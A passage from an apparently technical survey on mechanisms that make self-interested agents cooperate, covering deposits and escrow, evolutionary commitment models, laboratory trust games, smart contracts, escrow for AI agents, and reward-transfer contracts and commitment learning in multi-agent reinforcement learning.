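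One response is to destroy the forfeited money. A then gains nothing from a false complaint, but it also gets no compensation for a real failure and may not report one. A could still threaten to complain unless B pays it. The money B loses through honest errors is also destroyed instead of going to A.

Another solution is to make A post a deposit too, which it loses if an investigation finds its complaint false. If investigations expose 80% of false complaints, A's deposit must be at least 0.2 × 5.71/0.8 = 1.43. Locking that up costs A about 0.39 of the 3.29 it expects from the exchange. A may also hesitate to report real failures if it could lose its deposit through a mistaken finding.

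The person or program that runs the check can also be dishonest. B gains by skipping the job and bribing the checker as long as the bribe is less than 4. A larger deposit doesn't prevent this, and it lets a corrupt checker demand more from an honest B by threatening to report a failure. The checker needs to have more to lose than B could offer, or several independent checkers have to agree, and either safeguard adds to the cost.

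Whoever holds the deposit must also be willing to keep it after a breach. McEvoy (2025), writing about environmental agreements between countries, says a penalty must be large enough to deter a breach and credible, meaning that somebody will impose it.

If nobody can tell good work from bad, p equals q and no deposit is large enough. More often, the check can detect some ways of cheating but not others. Suppose B can do the job badly at a cost of 0.5, and the check rejects bad work 20% of the time and good work 10% of the time. Bad work saves B 3.5, so the deposit would have to be 3.5/(0.2 − 0.1) = 35. B would not accept a deposit that large, so the designer needs a better check.

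*Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) proves a more general version of this limit. Payments can create any desired incentives only if the mechanism can infer essentially everything that happened. For schemes the paper calls self-contained, the largest penalty must grow in proportion to the desired level of security. When players can see every earlier move, a computer can find the best deposit scheme in a reasonable time, or show that none exists. The paper conjectures that this becomes much harder when some moves are hidden.

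### Populations that ask for commitments

So far, the designer has decided that B must post a deposit. Agents might also start asking each other for commitments on their own. Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, model this in a population whose members play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and tend to copy whoever does well. There are four types:

- **Proposers** pay a set-up cost s to ask for a commitment before each game. They cooperate if the other player agrees and don't play otherwise.
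- **Plain cooperators** agree when asked and always cooperate, but never propose.
- **Refusers** reject commitments and always defect.
- **Fake committers** agree when asked and then defect, and have to pay the proposer compensation K.

Proposers have to do well enough against both kinds of defector. In a donation game with benefit b, cost c and set-up cost s, two proposers earn b − c − s/2 each on average, since only one of them pays s. A fake committer who meets a proposer pays it compensation K, which leaves the proposer with K − c − s and the fake committer with b − K. Two fake committers get nothing from each other.

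In a large population, a single newcomer is more likely to take over than chance alone would predict if its payoff against its own type, plus twice its payoff against the residents, exceeds what the residents get by the same weighting. For a proposer among fake committers, this means

(b − c − s/2) + 2(K − c − s) > b − K, which simplifies to **K > c + 5s/6**.

Against refusers, a proposer loses s each time it asks, and the same calculation requires **s < 0.4(b − c)**. When both conditions hold, proposers are also more likely to replace either kind of defector than to be replaced by it.

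With A and B's payoffs, the set-up cost must be below 2.4. If it is 0.5, compensation must be above 4.42. The deposit formula with a perfect check gives a similar minimum of 4 for D. The compensation threshold is 0.42 higher because proposers must also recover the set-up cost.

Han and colleagues ran the model with 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, s = 0.05 and K = 4. The population consisted entirely of proposers 77% of the time and entirely of refusers 19% of the time. Plain cooperators eventually replace proposers because they do slightly better by never paying the set-up cost. Nobody then asks for commitments, so defectors can exploit the cooperators.

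In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues look more closely at players who let others pay the set-up cost. These "acceptors" cooperate if somebody else proposes a commitment and defect otherwise. In one-shot games, they settle into a stable mixture with proposers. With A and B's payoffs and a set-up cost of 0.5, the paper's formula gives about 96% proposers and 4% acceptors.

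That figure applies when proposers pay only after the other player has agreed. Proposers can then keep defectors out on their own, and acceptors slightly reduce cooperation. If proposers have to pay before they get an answer, they also pay for every proposal that is refused, and defectors take over if there are no acceptors. A designer can avoid relying on acceptors by letting agents ask cheaply whether a partner is interested before anyone pays to draw up the agreement. When the game is repeated, acceptors generally reduce cooperation.

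Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also tried a version in which both players post a deposit and a defector's deposit is destroyed instead of going to its partner. The results were very similar, so destroying the deposit does little harm in this model.

Every breach is detected in these models, and the conditions don't show how quickly A and B would learn from their own rewards to ask for commitments.

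### Rewarding agents that keep their word

A deposit or fine affects only agents that have joined the commitment. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, compares punishing players who break a commitment with rewarding those who keep it, using the same budget per player. For committed cooperation to do well under either scheme, the budget has to exceed the cost of cooperating. With a budget of 2, a benefit of b = 2 and a cost of c = 1 for cooperating, rewards favor committed cooperation if joining costs less than 6, while punishments favor it only if joining costs less than 2.

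Rewards work better than punishment because they also give players a reason to join, whereas players can avoid punishment by never committing. Spending part of the budget on rewards for joining often increases cooperation further, especially if joining is expensive. But if too much of the budget goes to these rewards, too little is left to make players keep their word, and fake committers take over. The comparison assumes that a unit of reward costs the institution as much as a unit of punishment. When most players cooperate, an institution has to pay rewards constantly but rarely has to punish anyone.

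In these models, players can't leave after committing. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) adds that option. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and if either player leaves, both get a fixed amount between 0 and 1. A commitment takes effect only if both players accept it, and each then pays a cost.

Being able to leave made players more willing to commit, but it didn't make them cooperate. Without any rewards, cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as committing cost anything, and most players left instead. Song and Han then tested two rules for rewarding players who had committed:

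- **The strict rule** rewards only those who cooperate.
- **The flexible rule** rewards everyone who doesn't defect, including those who leave.

When the payoff for leaving was 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough for cooperation to take over under the strict rule. The flexible rule produced less cooperation because players could commit, leave and still collect the reward. But it sometimes produced higher social welfare, mainly when the payoff for leaving was high and the reward was 0.5 or less, because letting players take the better alternative was then worth more than making them stay and cooperate.

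Song and Han study rewards paid by an institution, but a deposit contract raises the same question of what happens when an agent withdraws. Returning B's deposit if it withdraws before A has worked does no harm and makes B more willing to sign. But the deposit is useless if B can also recover it by withdrawing after A has worked, because withdrawing at that point is the same as defecting.

### Deposits in the laboratory

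*Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007) reports an experiment in which people faced almost the same problem as A and B. An investor could keep 2 units of money or invest them, in which case a second player received 8 units. The second player could split the 8 units evenly or keep them all. Beforehand, the second player could place money in escrow, which they would lose if they kept all 8 units. Nobody received the forfeited money.

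The second player gains 4 by keeping everything instead of splitting, so a selfish player should split only if the deposit is above 4. The experiment included versions with and without a deposit that large. When players could choose the large deposit, they nearly always did. Investors then generally invested, and the second players generally split the money.

With a small deposit or none, many people still invested and split at first, but investing and splitting both became less common over the rounds. The small deposit helped for a while even though it didn't change which choice paid best, but among the second players this benefit faded with experience. A deposit that is too small should have even less effect on agents that learn only from their own reward.

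Bracht and Feltovich found only weak evidence that financial penalties crowd out people's natural willingness to cooperate, as some researchers worry they do. Their results were similar whether the second player chose the deposit or the experimenters imposed it.

In *Does giving a deposit increase trust and trustworthiness?*, Servátka, Tucker and Vadovič (2009) tested a different arrangement, which needs no third party because the second player pays the deposit directly to the first. If B gave A 4 in advance, A would no longer lose anything by working, even if B then refused. But the payment gives B no reason to work unless B gets the money back for working.

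Groups add the problem that each member would like the others to sign while it stays out. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, propose a solution in two stages:

1. Every member decides whether to pay a deposit.
2. If all have paid, each gets its deposit back by contributing its share. If anyone hasn't, everybody gets their deposit back and the group plays the ordinary game.

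If the deposit is large enough, everyone paying it and then contributing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the public goods game with three players and a factor of 1.5, a player who keeps its 1 unit gains 0.5, so the deposit must exceed 0.5 if the check is perfect. Nobody gains by staying out, because the agreement then collapses and nobody contributes.

*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested deposits of this kind in the laboratory. Groups came close to the best possible outcome when an agreement needed everyone to join. Without that requirement, deposits were much less effective and sometimes made things worse. The requirement is therefore as important as the size of the deposit. But it also lets a single member block the agreement, which is a serious weakness in a large group or one with a faulty agent.

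### Contracts that make the investment themselves

When cooperating means paying money into a project, a program can hold the money and invest it directly, so nobody has to check afterward whether the agents performed. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) study this in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, using smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that nobody can change once they are running.

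Each agent submits a rule for how much it will invest depending on what the others invest, along with a deposit that covers the most it could owe. A coordinating contract searches for a set of investments that fits every rule, makes those investments and returns the rest of the deposits.

If both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma commit to match each other, their rules allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, like the matching promises discussed earlier. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each agent judges a set of rules by the outcome it likes best among those the rules allow, and they count the rules as an equilibrium only if all agents like the same outcome best. Both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the matching rules support cooperation. A real coordinating contract would need an explicit instruction to pick that outcome.

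For public goods games, they recommend that each agent match the average investment of the others, rounded down. Suppose three agents can each invest a whole number of units up to 10, and the factor is again 1.5. If all follow this rule, each invests 10 and gains 5. An agent that commits to investing only 9 brings the others down to 9 too, so it gains only 4.5. If it invests nothing, the others' investments also fall to zero.

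Rounding up would spoil this. If one agent invested 9 and the rest invested 10, each of the rest would round the others' average of 9.5 up to 10 and keep investing 10. The agent that invested 9 would then gain 5.5, and every agent would want to do the same.

With two agents, these rules can support a similar range of outcomes to the conditional promises of Kalai and colleagues. With four or more, they can support every outcome, including very bad ones. Gudmundsson and Hougaard therefore focus on safe rules, which never leave an agent with less than it could guarantee itself. One safe rule is to match the average, rounded down.

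The method avoids errors in checking because the contract controls the money. But the contract can't do B's job, and if the agents promise work instead of money, somebody still has to report to the contract whether they have done it. The agents also have to lock up the largest amount they might invest, even if they invest much less.

### Escrow for AI agents

Several papers from 2026 propose escrow or deposits for AI agents that do paid work. They describe designs rather than services already in use, so they don't provide the error rates a designer would need to set a deposit.

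In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) describes one agent hiring another through a smart contract, which holds the payment until the second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has completed a computation. This suits computations that a program can verify. Most other work, such as writing a report, needs a person or another model to judge it, and both make mistakes.

*Quantifying Trust* separates jobs by what the user could lose. For ordinary jobs, the agent's fee stays in escrow until its work passes an evaluation. If the agent will handle the user's money, for example to exchange currency, the provider must also post collateral before receiving the money, and the user can buy insurance.

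Withholding the fee isn't enough to deter theft when an agent handles much more money than it earns. An agent that handles 1,000 for a fee of 5 could gain 1,000 by stealing it, so losing the fee would hardly matter. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the deposit formula gives a collateral of about 1,429, more than the agent is handling. Better checking can bring this down toward 1,000 but no further. For large sums, limiting what the agent can do with the money may be cheaper.

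An agent with no money could put up something else. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests computing time, a public audit record or a reward it has already earned, but leaves the details to future work. Xu suggests that agents stake their reputation. But Xu also wants any agent to be able to create its own identity without permission, so an agent could escape a bad reputation by taking a new name.

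*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes bonds to pay for harm that agents cause as a side effect of their work. It cites Google's Agent Payments Protocol and a proposed Ethereum standard called "Trustless agents". A payment system can move money between agents, but an escrow service also needs a way to decide whether an agent has earned the money.

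An operator may also try to game the contract. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) considers contracts that charge an operator for each risky action its agent takes. In one set of tests, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid output about 36% of the time. An invalid action never runs, so a poorly designed contract would count it as safe and charge nothing, and an operator could save money by using a less reliable model. Chen shows that a fee for each invalid output removes this advantage if the fee is at least as large as the average charge. A deposit contract should likewise count an unreadable result as a failure to perform, although this raises q if honest agents sometimes make formatting errors.

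Operators could also spread their activity across several agents or accounts so that each appears to carry little risk. Chen proposes adding up the risk across everything under the same control. Similarly, each deal needs its own deposit, or a shared deposit has to cover them all. If B used one deposit of 5.71 to secure deals with ten partners, it could cheat all of them, save 40 and lose only the deposit.

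## Contracts that move reward between learning agents

A deposit ties up money before anyone has worked, and B must be able to afford it. A reward contract can avoid this by moving reward between the agents as they act, so that a worker collects its payment in the same step as it bears its cost.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, add such contracts to a Markov game:

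1. Before play starts, one agent proposes a rule that moves reward between the agents depending on the state and their actions. The rule is zero-sum, so whatever one agent pays, others receive.
2. Each of the other agents accepts or rejects the rule.
3. If all accept, the rule binds them for the whole game, and each learns from its reward after the transfers. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game.

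In their Prisoner's Dilemma example, an agent that defects against a cooperator pays it 1.5:

| Actions | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Only the first cooperates | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Only the second cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

With the contract, an agent facing a cooperator gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 has the same effect, because without the contract an agent gains 1 by defecting in either case. When both agents cooperate, neither pays.

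During training, the program that runs the environment can enforce the contract by changing the agents' rewards. Agents with different owners need something real to transfer, usually money. Tewolde and colleagues point out that such a transfer isn't always possible, because a thing may be worth much less to the agent that receives it than to the one that gives it up.

### Paying when the cost arises

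Suppose A and B, in their original exchange, sign a contract under which whoever benefits from a job pays the worker 5 immediately. A works, loses 4 and collects 5. B gets 10 and pays 5. Three steps later they swap roles, and B gains 1 by working, whereas without the contract it would lose 4.

The contract replaces one delayed exchange with two immediate purchases. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 4.65 to A and 5.73 to B, compared with 3.29 and 7.08 if both worked without it. The total is the same, but neither agent has to trust the other to return a favor. Any payment between 4 and 10 makes both better off on each job.

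It also makes learning easier. A's first reward for working is now +1, so a Q-learning agent's estimate of the value of working becomes positive after one attempt instead of 39.

Christoffersen and colleagues use the same idea in Cleanup, where the contract transfers reward to an agent as soon as it cleans. Suppose an agent gives up 0.6 in apples it could have picked in order to remove a piece of waste, and this produces two extra apples 20 steps later. If five agents share the apples equally, the cleaner's share is worth only 0.33 at γ = 0.99, so it keeps picking apples instead of cleaning. A transfer of 0.3 per piece raises its total to 0.63, which is more than the 0.6 it gives up. The other four agents each give up 0.075 and receive apples worth 0.33.

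The delay remains, since these four now pay before the apples grow. But the contract collects their payments automatically, so they only have to decide once whether paying is worthwhile, when they choose whether to sign. They can decide by comparing whole games played with and without the contract.

The contract still has to reward cleaning only when it helps. If the river is already clean enough for apples to grow at full speed, a reward for each piece of waste removed will keep agents cleaning for no benefit. If the reward is the same whatever the state of the river, it will be too high when the river is clean or too low when it is dirty.

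### When contracts guarantee the best outcome

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with such contracts maximizes social welfare. This is much stronger than many results on commitment, which show only that a good equilibrium exists, possibly alongside bad ones. The result requires a single proposer, agents that can observe the full state of the game, and a set of contracts rich enough to include the one the proposer needs. Full observation is unnecessary if the contract can detect any departure from the agreed behavior.

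The Prisoner's Dilemma above shows how the proof works:

1. If the responder rejects the contract, both agents defect and get −2 each.
2. The responder therefore accepts any contract that gives it more than −2.
3. The proposer can write a contract that makes an agent pay more for defecting than it could gain. The same contract can require the responder to pay the proposer a fee when both cooperate.
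4. Mutual cooperation gives the pair a total of −2, the highest available. With a fee just under 1, the responder ends slightly above −2 and the proposer slightly below 0.
5. A contract that led to a lower total would leave less for the proposer, because the responder would still need its −2. The proposer therefore does best by maximizing the total.

With more than two agents, rejecting every contract can remain an equilibrium if the responders vote at the same time, as in the setup of Tewolde and colleagues. If they vote one after another, the last responder will accept any contract that benefits it. The one before it knows this and accepts too, and so on back to the first.

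The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), adds that a richer set of contracts raises welfare even when agents can't observe everything. In practice, a designer can't simply allow every contract, because learning agents would have to search through them all.

The guarantee covers total reward, not how the agents divide it, and the proposer can take the whole gain. If A and B chose at the same moment and A wrote the contract, A could end with almost 12 and B with just over 0. B's owner would have little reason to take part, and B would have trouble learning to accept the contract for such a small gain.

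A narrower set of contracts can protect the responder. If the only contracts available transfer reward from a defector to a cooperator, no reward moves when both cooperate, and the proposer can't take more than its equal share. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) instead train a principal, the party that offers the contracts, to aim for fairness. It learns to offer every agent the same simple contract, which evens out their rewards in a sequential social dilemma without reducing overall performance. A self-interested proposer would have no reason to even out rewards.

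Christoffersen and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the guarantee fails when there is a second proposer. The proof of the guarantee assumes that the responder gets a fixed amount if it rejects the offer. This no longer holds once the responder can make its own offer, and each agent can then use its offer to increase its own share at the expense of the total.

### Gifts and promises that need no consent

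Agents that can give each other reward may still need a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Wang and colleagues that adding voluntary gifts leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that gives away 1 unit of reward is always 1 unit worse off, and the recipient keeps the gift whether it cooperates or not. A self-interested agent therefore gives nothing, and defecting yields as much reward as before.

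Gifts could still help agents choose between equilibria that already exist. An agent that happens to receive a gift after hunting stag may hunt stag more often, and once both hunters do so, neither needs further gifts.

Agents can also exchange rewards under a fixed protocol instead of deciding each time whether to give. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) has agents send each other tokens that count as reward. In three social dilemmas, this produced significantly more cooperation than earlier methods in which agents reward their peers. The protocol builds the exchange into the agents, so the result doesn't show that an agent free to keep its reward would choose to join.

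A promise of payment has more effect than a gift if it binds the payer and depends on what the recipient does. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely over clearly defined rights will reach an efficient outcome. If an action costs one person less than it benefits another, the person who benefits can pay the other to take it.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, found that this can fail even when contracts cost nothing and everyone knows all the payoffs. In their model, the players simultaneously announce what they will pay for each combination of actions. The announcements bind the payers and don't need the recipients' consent.

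In the main example, two people can each pay 5 to contribute to something they both use. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person, and the second is worth another 3 to each. If both contribute, each ends with 2. If only one does, the contributor ends with −1 and the other with 4.

Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then never worse than holding back, and both can end with 2. But the first agent can do better by instead promising to pay the second slightly more than 1 for each contribution, including the first agent's own. This cancels over half of the 2 that the first agent would receive for contributing, so it is certain to hold back. The second agent then contributes to collect the payment. The first ends with almost 3 and the second with almost nothing.

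Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a test based on each player's solo payoff, which is the most the player could secure if it were the only one able to make promises. In a two-player game, promises can't support any outcome that gives a player less than its solo payoff. Here each player's solo payoff is 3, so an outcome would need a total payoff of at least 6 to satisfy both, but the highest possible total is 4.

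Whether this result rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the payoffs, although Tewolde and colleagues describe it as doing so. An agent can always defect and pay the other just enough to cooperate alone. If A and B choose at the same moment, A can pay B 4 to work and gain 10 from that work, which leaves A with 6, the same as when both work. Their game therefore just passes the test, as does the example from Christoffersen and colleagues. If the two jobs partly duplicated each other, so that both working gave each agent only 5, the promises would fail because buying the other's work would leave an agent with more. Where the two options tie, a learning agent has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to buying the other's work.

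A promise to pay can also serve as a threat. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, show this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| First driver goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The drivers' total reward is highest, at 3, when the first swerves and the second goes straight. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 only if that happens. Swerving would then leave the first driver with −19, which is worse than a crash, so it will certainly go straight and the second has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, while the total falls to 2. The second driver would reject the offer if it could.

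### Requiring consent

Geffner and colleagues first consider letting every player vote on whether to keep or cancel all the promises, with a single vote enough to cancel them. This veto can restore any welfare-maximizing outcome that makes everyone better off than some equilibrium of the original game. But they consider the veto unrealistic because it lets players cancel each other's binding contracts.

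Their alternative is a series of small pledges. In each round, every player can add to what it promises to pay for each outcome, up to a fixed cap. The players continue to another round only if all agree. Otherwise, they play the game with the pledges made so far.

One of their examples amounts to a joint project. If neither player takes part, both get 0. If only one does, both lose 2. If both do, the first gains 10 and the second loses 3. In each of six rounds, the first player pledges to pay the second 1 if both take part. Both then take part, and the total payment of 6 leaves the first with 4 and the second with 3. If either departs from this plan, the pledges stop and neither takes part.

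The cap keeps that threat believable. With a large pledge, both agents declining to take part might no longer be an equilibrium, but a pledge of 1 can't change that. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual cases, small pledges can achieve the same outcomes as the vote to cancel. Using small pledges, like splitting a job into pieces, limits how much one agent can do to the other in one step.

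Unlike the theorem with a single proposer, this result doesn't rule out bad equilibria. Players might also disagree about how to divide the gain. Geffner and colleagues suggest setting a default division, such as equal shares, and note that any player can end the pledging after the first round, before the game has changed much.

*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that more efficient outcomes of a certain type survive when two players take turns making binding offers than when they announce them at the same time. A designer can also help by restricting what players may promise. Jackson and Wilkie note that earlier work on matching plans reached efficient outcomes because each player could pay only in proportion to the other's contribution, and so could not promise payments that depended on their own.

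Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that contract negotiations between two players are efficient whether or not the players have to take part. But when there are more than two players and participation is voluntary, some situations have only inefficient outcomes. As with group deposits, a player may do better by staying out while the others pay.

### Sharing a fixed part of every reward

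Agents can agree once to share a fixed part of all their rewards, which avoids having to specify payments for particular actions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the largest part of their own rewards that agents can keep if a socially optimal action is to be each agent's best choice whatever the others do. The more they can keep, the easier the dilemma is to resolve.

Suppose A and B each keep a share s of their reward and give the rest to the other. A job costs the worker c and gives the other b. The worker bears only s × c of the cost and receives (1 − s) × b of the benefit. Working is at least as good as refusing if

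**s ≤ b/(b + c)**.

Each agent can keep at most 71% of its reward when b = 10 and c = 4, and at most two-thirds in the example from Christoffersen and colleagues, where b = 2 and c = 1.

Suppose each player in a public goods game gives away a share of its reward, divided equally among the other players. With n players and a multiplication factor of m, contributing is then in a player's interest if each player keeps no more than m/n of its reward. If the factor is 1.5, each player can keep half when there are three players but only 5% when there are 30.

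Larger groups aren't always this difficult. Imagine agents in a circle, each of which can do a job for the next one, again with b = 10 and c = 4. Each agent could share its reward equally with all the others or give the whole shared part to the one agent that helps it:

| Number of agents | Public goods game, factor 1.5 | Circle, sharing with everyone | Circle, sharing only with the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
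| 3 | Keep 50% | Keep 56% | Keep 71% |
| 5 | Keep 30% | Keep 38% | Keep 71% |
| 10 | Keep 15% | Keep 22% | Keep 71% |
| 30 | Keep 5% | Keep 8% | Keep 71% |

Willis and colleagues likewise conclude that the effect of group size on cooperation depends on who affects whom and which transfers the agents may use. A larger group may be no harder to bring to cooperation, or its members may have to share almost all their rewards. Their algorithm finds an efficient set of transfers for any number of agents.

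Under reward sharing, an agent still gets its share only when the benefit arrives. If the benefit comes k steps late, b in the formula becomes γᵏb. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agents can keep up to 75% of their own rewards with no delay, but only 51% with a delay of 10 steps. Reward sharing still makes cooperation possible at this delay, where grim trigger fails with these payoffs. A payment for the action itself avoids the wait, but somebody has to observe the action.

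To enforce a sharing contract, somebody only has to observe what each agent earns, which gives agents a reason to hide or understate their rewards. If B receives benefits that no one else can see, A can't tell whether it got its full 29%.

### Teaching agents to use contracts

In an equilibrium, agents already know how everyone will behave under every contract. Learning agents have to discover this, and ordinary training makes them learn to propose, vote and play all at once. They can't judge a contract until they have learned to play well under it, but they only get to practice under contracts that are accepted.

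The problem grows with the number of agents. If each responder starts by accepting half of all proposals, then one proposal in two takes effect in a two-agent game, one in eight with four agents, and one in 128 with eight. An agent may also make hundreds of moves per game but vote only once, so it gets far less practice at voting than at playing.

Christoffersen and colleagues address this with Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA, which trains the agents in two phases:

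1. The trainer draws contracts at random and puts them into force without a vote. Each agent can see the current contract and learns to play under the whole range of them.
2. The trainer freezes these playing policies, and the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept.

The method is multi-objective because each contract gives the agents different rewards to maximize. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent learns in the first phase to defect when the payment is 0.5 and to cooperate when it is 1.5. In the second phase, the agent can compare the two contracts by the rewards they lead to, without relearning the game. The first phase also has to cover play without a contract, so the agents know what they would get by rejecting one.

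Christoffersen and colleagues tested MOCA in one-move games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, and in longer games that simulated traffic, pollution (Cleanup) and a shared resource (Harvest). They used groups of two, four and eight agents. MOCA generally achieved higher social welfare than training the agents separately, letting them give gifts, or training them with contracts in the ordinary way. The exceptions were Public Goods and Harvest with two agents. Ordinary contract training had particular trouble in the larger games.

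These results show that selfish agents can learn to use a contract once someone has worked out roughly what it should reward. The researchers supplied a suitable form of contract for each game, and the agents chose its terms. The researchers also trained all the agents together, whereas agents with different owners would have to agree to the first phase, when they cannot refuse a contract. MOCA has done worse in some later comparisons by other researchers who used it as a baseline.

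Later work has begun to automate the choice of contract. Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search for contracts that are feasible and perform well. Testing a single contract can mean training a whole group of agents, so their method saves trials by testing next the contract that should reveal the most about the best available trade-offs. In social dilemmas, it efficiently found contracts that improved both coordination and total reward.

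Language models can use payment contracts without this kind of training. When Tewolde and colleagues let six models propose and vote on contracts, the models achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation on average, compared with 7% without any mechanism. But GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B failed to solve the stag hunt with contracts, although they solved it with the other mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models to reason about.

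## Agreements that fix actions, and mediators that act for the agents

A reward contract requires something that one agent can transfer and another can use. Agents without such a resource can instead agree on what each will do and have a program enforce the agreement.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, tested such agreements in a game called Gifting. Each of the three players starts with five chips of its own color. On its turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. Whoever holds the most chips at the end receives a reward of 1, which tied players split. Players give away or discard all their own chips, so only chips received from others count.

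If nobody gives anything, each player gets a third. Two players who swap chips get half each and leave the third with nothing. But one of them has to give first, and the other can then throw its own chips away and win outright. Ordinary learning agents therefore stopped giving. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied another player's moves, the copied player learned to give. The agents could therefore cooperate with a reliable partner but couldn't become one.

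Hughes and colleagues then let every player make an offer at each step, naming a partner, an action for itself and an action for the partner. If two players made identical offers, the environment blocked all their actions except the agreed ones. Two agents with this ability consistently reached a two-way draw against a third without it. When all three had it, they competed for partners, signed more contracts and threw away fewer chips.

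A looser version gave agents six steps to do what they had promised and penalized any agent that didn't by 1. This was harder to learn because agents act almost at random early in training and break many of their contracts, so they learn to refuse contracts before they learn to keep them. To get around this, the researchers made agents offer random contracts much of the time during training, much as MOCA puts random contracts into force. The agents first signed contracts to give nothing, and later discovered contracts to swap chips. They still gave less than under enforced contracts, probably because they sometimes broke their promises.

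### Would anyone agree to clean?

Christoffersen and colleagues object that agents sign such an agreement only if it makes all of them better off without any payment. In Cleanup, an agent earns nothing for removing waste, so they argue that no agent would sign a contract to do it. The designer would also have to write the cleaning behavior by hand, whereas an agent that is paid for cleaning can learn to do it.

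In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), Willis and colleagues raise two practical problems with contracts that fix actions. An agent has to know which combinations of actions it would accept in every state, and if writing a contract has a cost, the agent incurs it at every step.

The argument about consent assumes that each agreement covers a single step. An agent might well agree to clean today if the same agreement made somebody else clean tomorrow.

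### Propose first, then commit

Agents can miss a good agreement just because their offers don't match. The Markov Commitment Game of Zhu and colleagues avoids this by having each agent propose only its own action and then decide whether to commit to the whole set of proposed actions. If any agent refuses, they all choose their actions freely.

Suppose two agents have ten actions each and only one of the 100 combinations is good for both. If each proposes a combination at random and the proposals must match, they agree on the good one once in 10,000 tries. If each instead proposes only its own action at random and then accepts the resulting plan half the time, they agree on the good one once in 400 tries.

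Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium in the version of A and B's game where they choose simultaneously. Suppose B proposes to work, commits only if A has also proposed to work, and refuses to work if there is no agreement. If A does the same, it gets 6. A gets at most 0 if it proposes to stay idle, because B then rejects the plan, or if it proposes to work and then rejects the plan itself. So A can't do better than 6, and neither can B.

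Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because if B rejects every plan and never works, nothing A proposes or accepts makes a difference. As with conditional promises, learning agents can escape this equilibrium by exploring if they propose working often enough.

### Learning what to propose

Zhu and colleagues train agents for this game with differentiable commitment learning. Each agent has a proposal policy, a commitment policy and an action policy for when there is no agreement. All three learn from the agent's own discounted reward. The action policy learns only from steps where somebody refused, because when everyone commits, the environment carries out the plan.

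Proposals are the hardest to learn, because a proposal affects an agent's reward only through the agents' later decisions to accept or reject it. Suppose B has proposed to work, and B accepts 60% of the time if A proposes to work and 10% of the time if A proposes to stay idle. Without an agreement, both get 0. If A always accepts, proposing to work is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to A, and proposing to stay idle is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.

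An ordinary learning agent would have to discover this by trying both proposals many times. A instead calculates how a small change in its proposals would change B's chance of committing, and how that would change A's own reward. It does this by passing its gradient, the direction in which its reward increases, back through B's commitment policy. Since a yes-or-no decision has no gradient, the method uses a smooth approximation of the decision during training.

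To do this, A needs to know B's commitment policy. A has direct access to it in the centralized version, but has to estimate B's policies from what B does in the decentralized one. The decentralized version suits agents with different owners better, but A also has to estimate how much B values each outcome, and the published algorithm does so using B's rewards, which B's owner might not want to reveal.

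An optional constraint favors plans that are good for everyone. If any agent's expected return is lower under the joint proposal than it would be without an agreement, training penalizes the proposal policies by the size of the shortfall. A plan in which A stays idle and B works leaves B with −4 instead of 0, so the penalty is 4. A plan in which both work has no penalty.

The constraint makes agents consider each other's losses when they propose plans, but it doesn't apply to the commitment policy, so an agent can still refuse any plan that is bad for it. Because a selfish owner could leave the constraint out, Zhu and colleagues tested the method with and without it.

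### The tests

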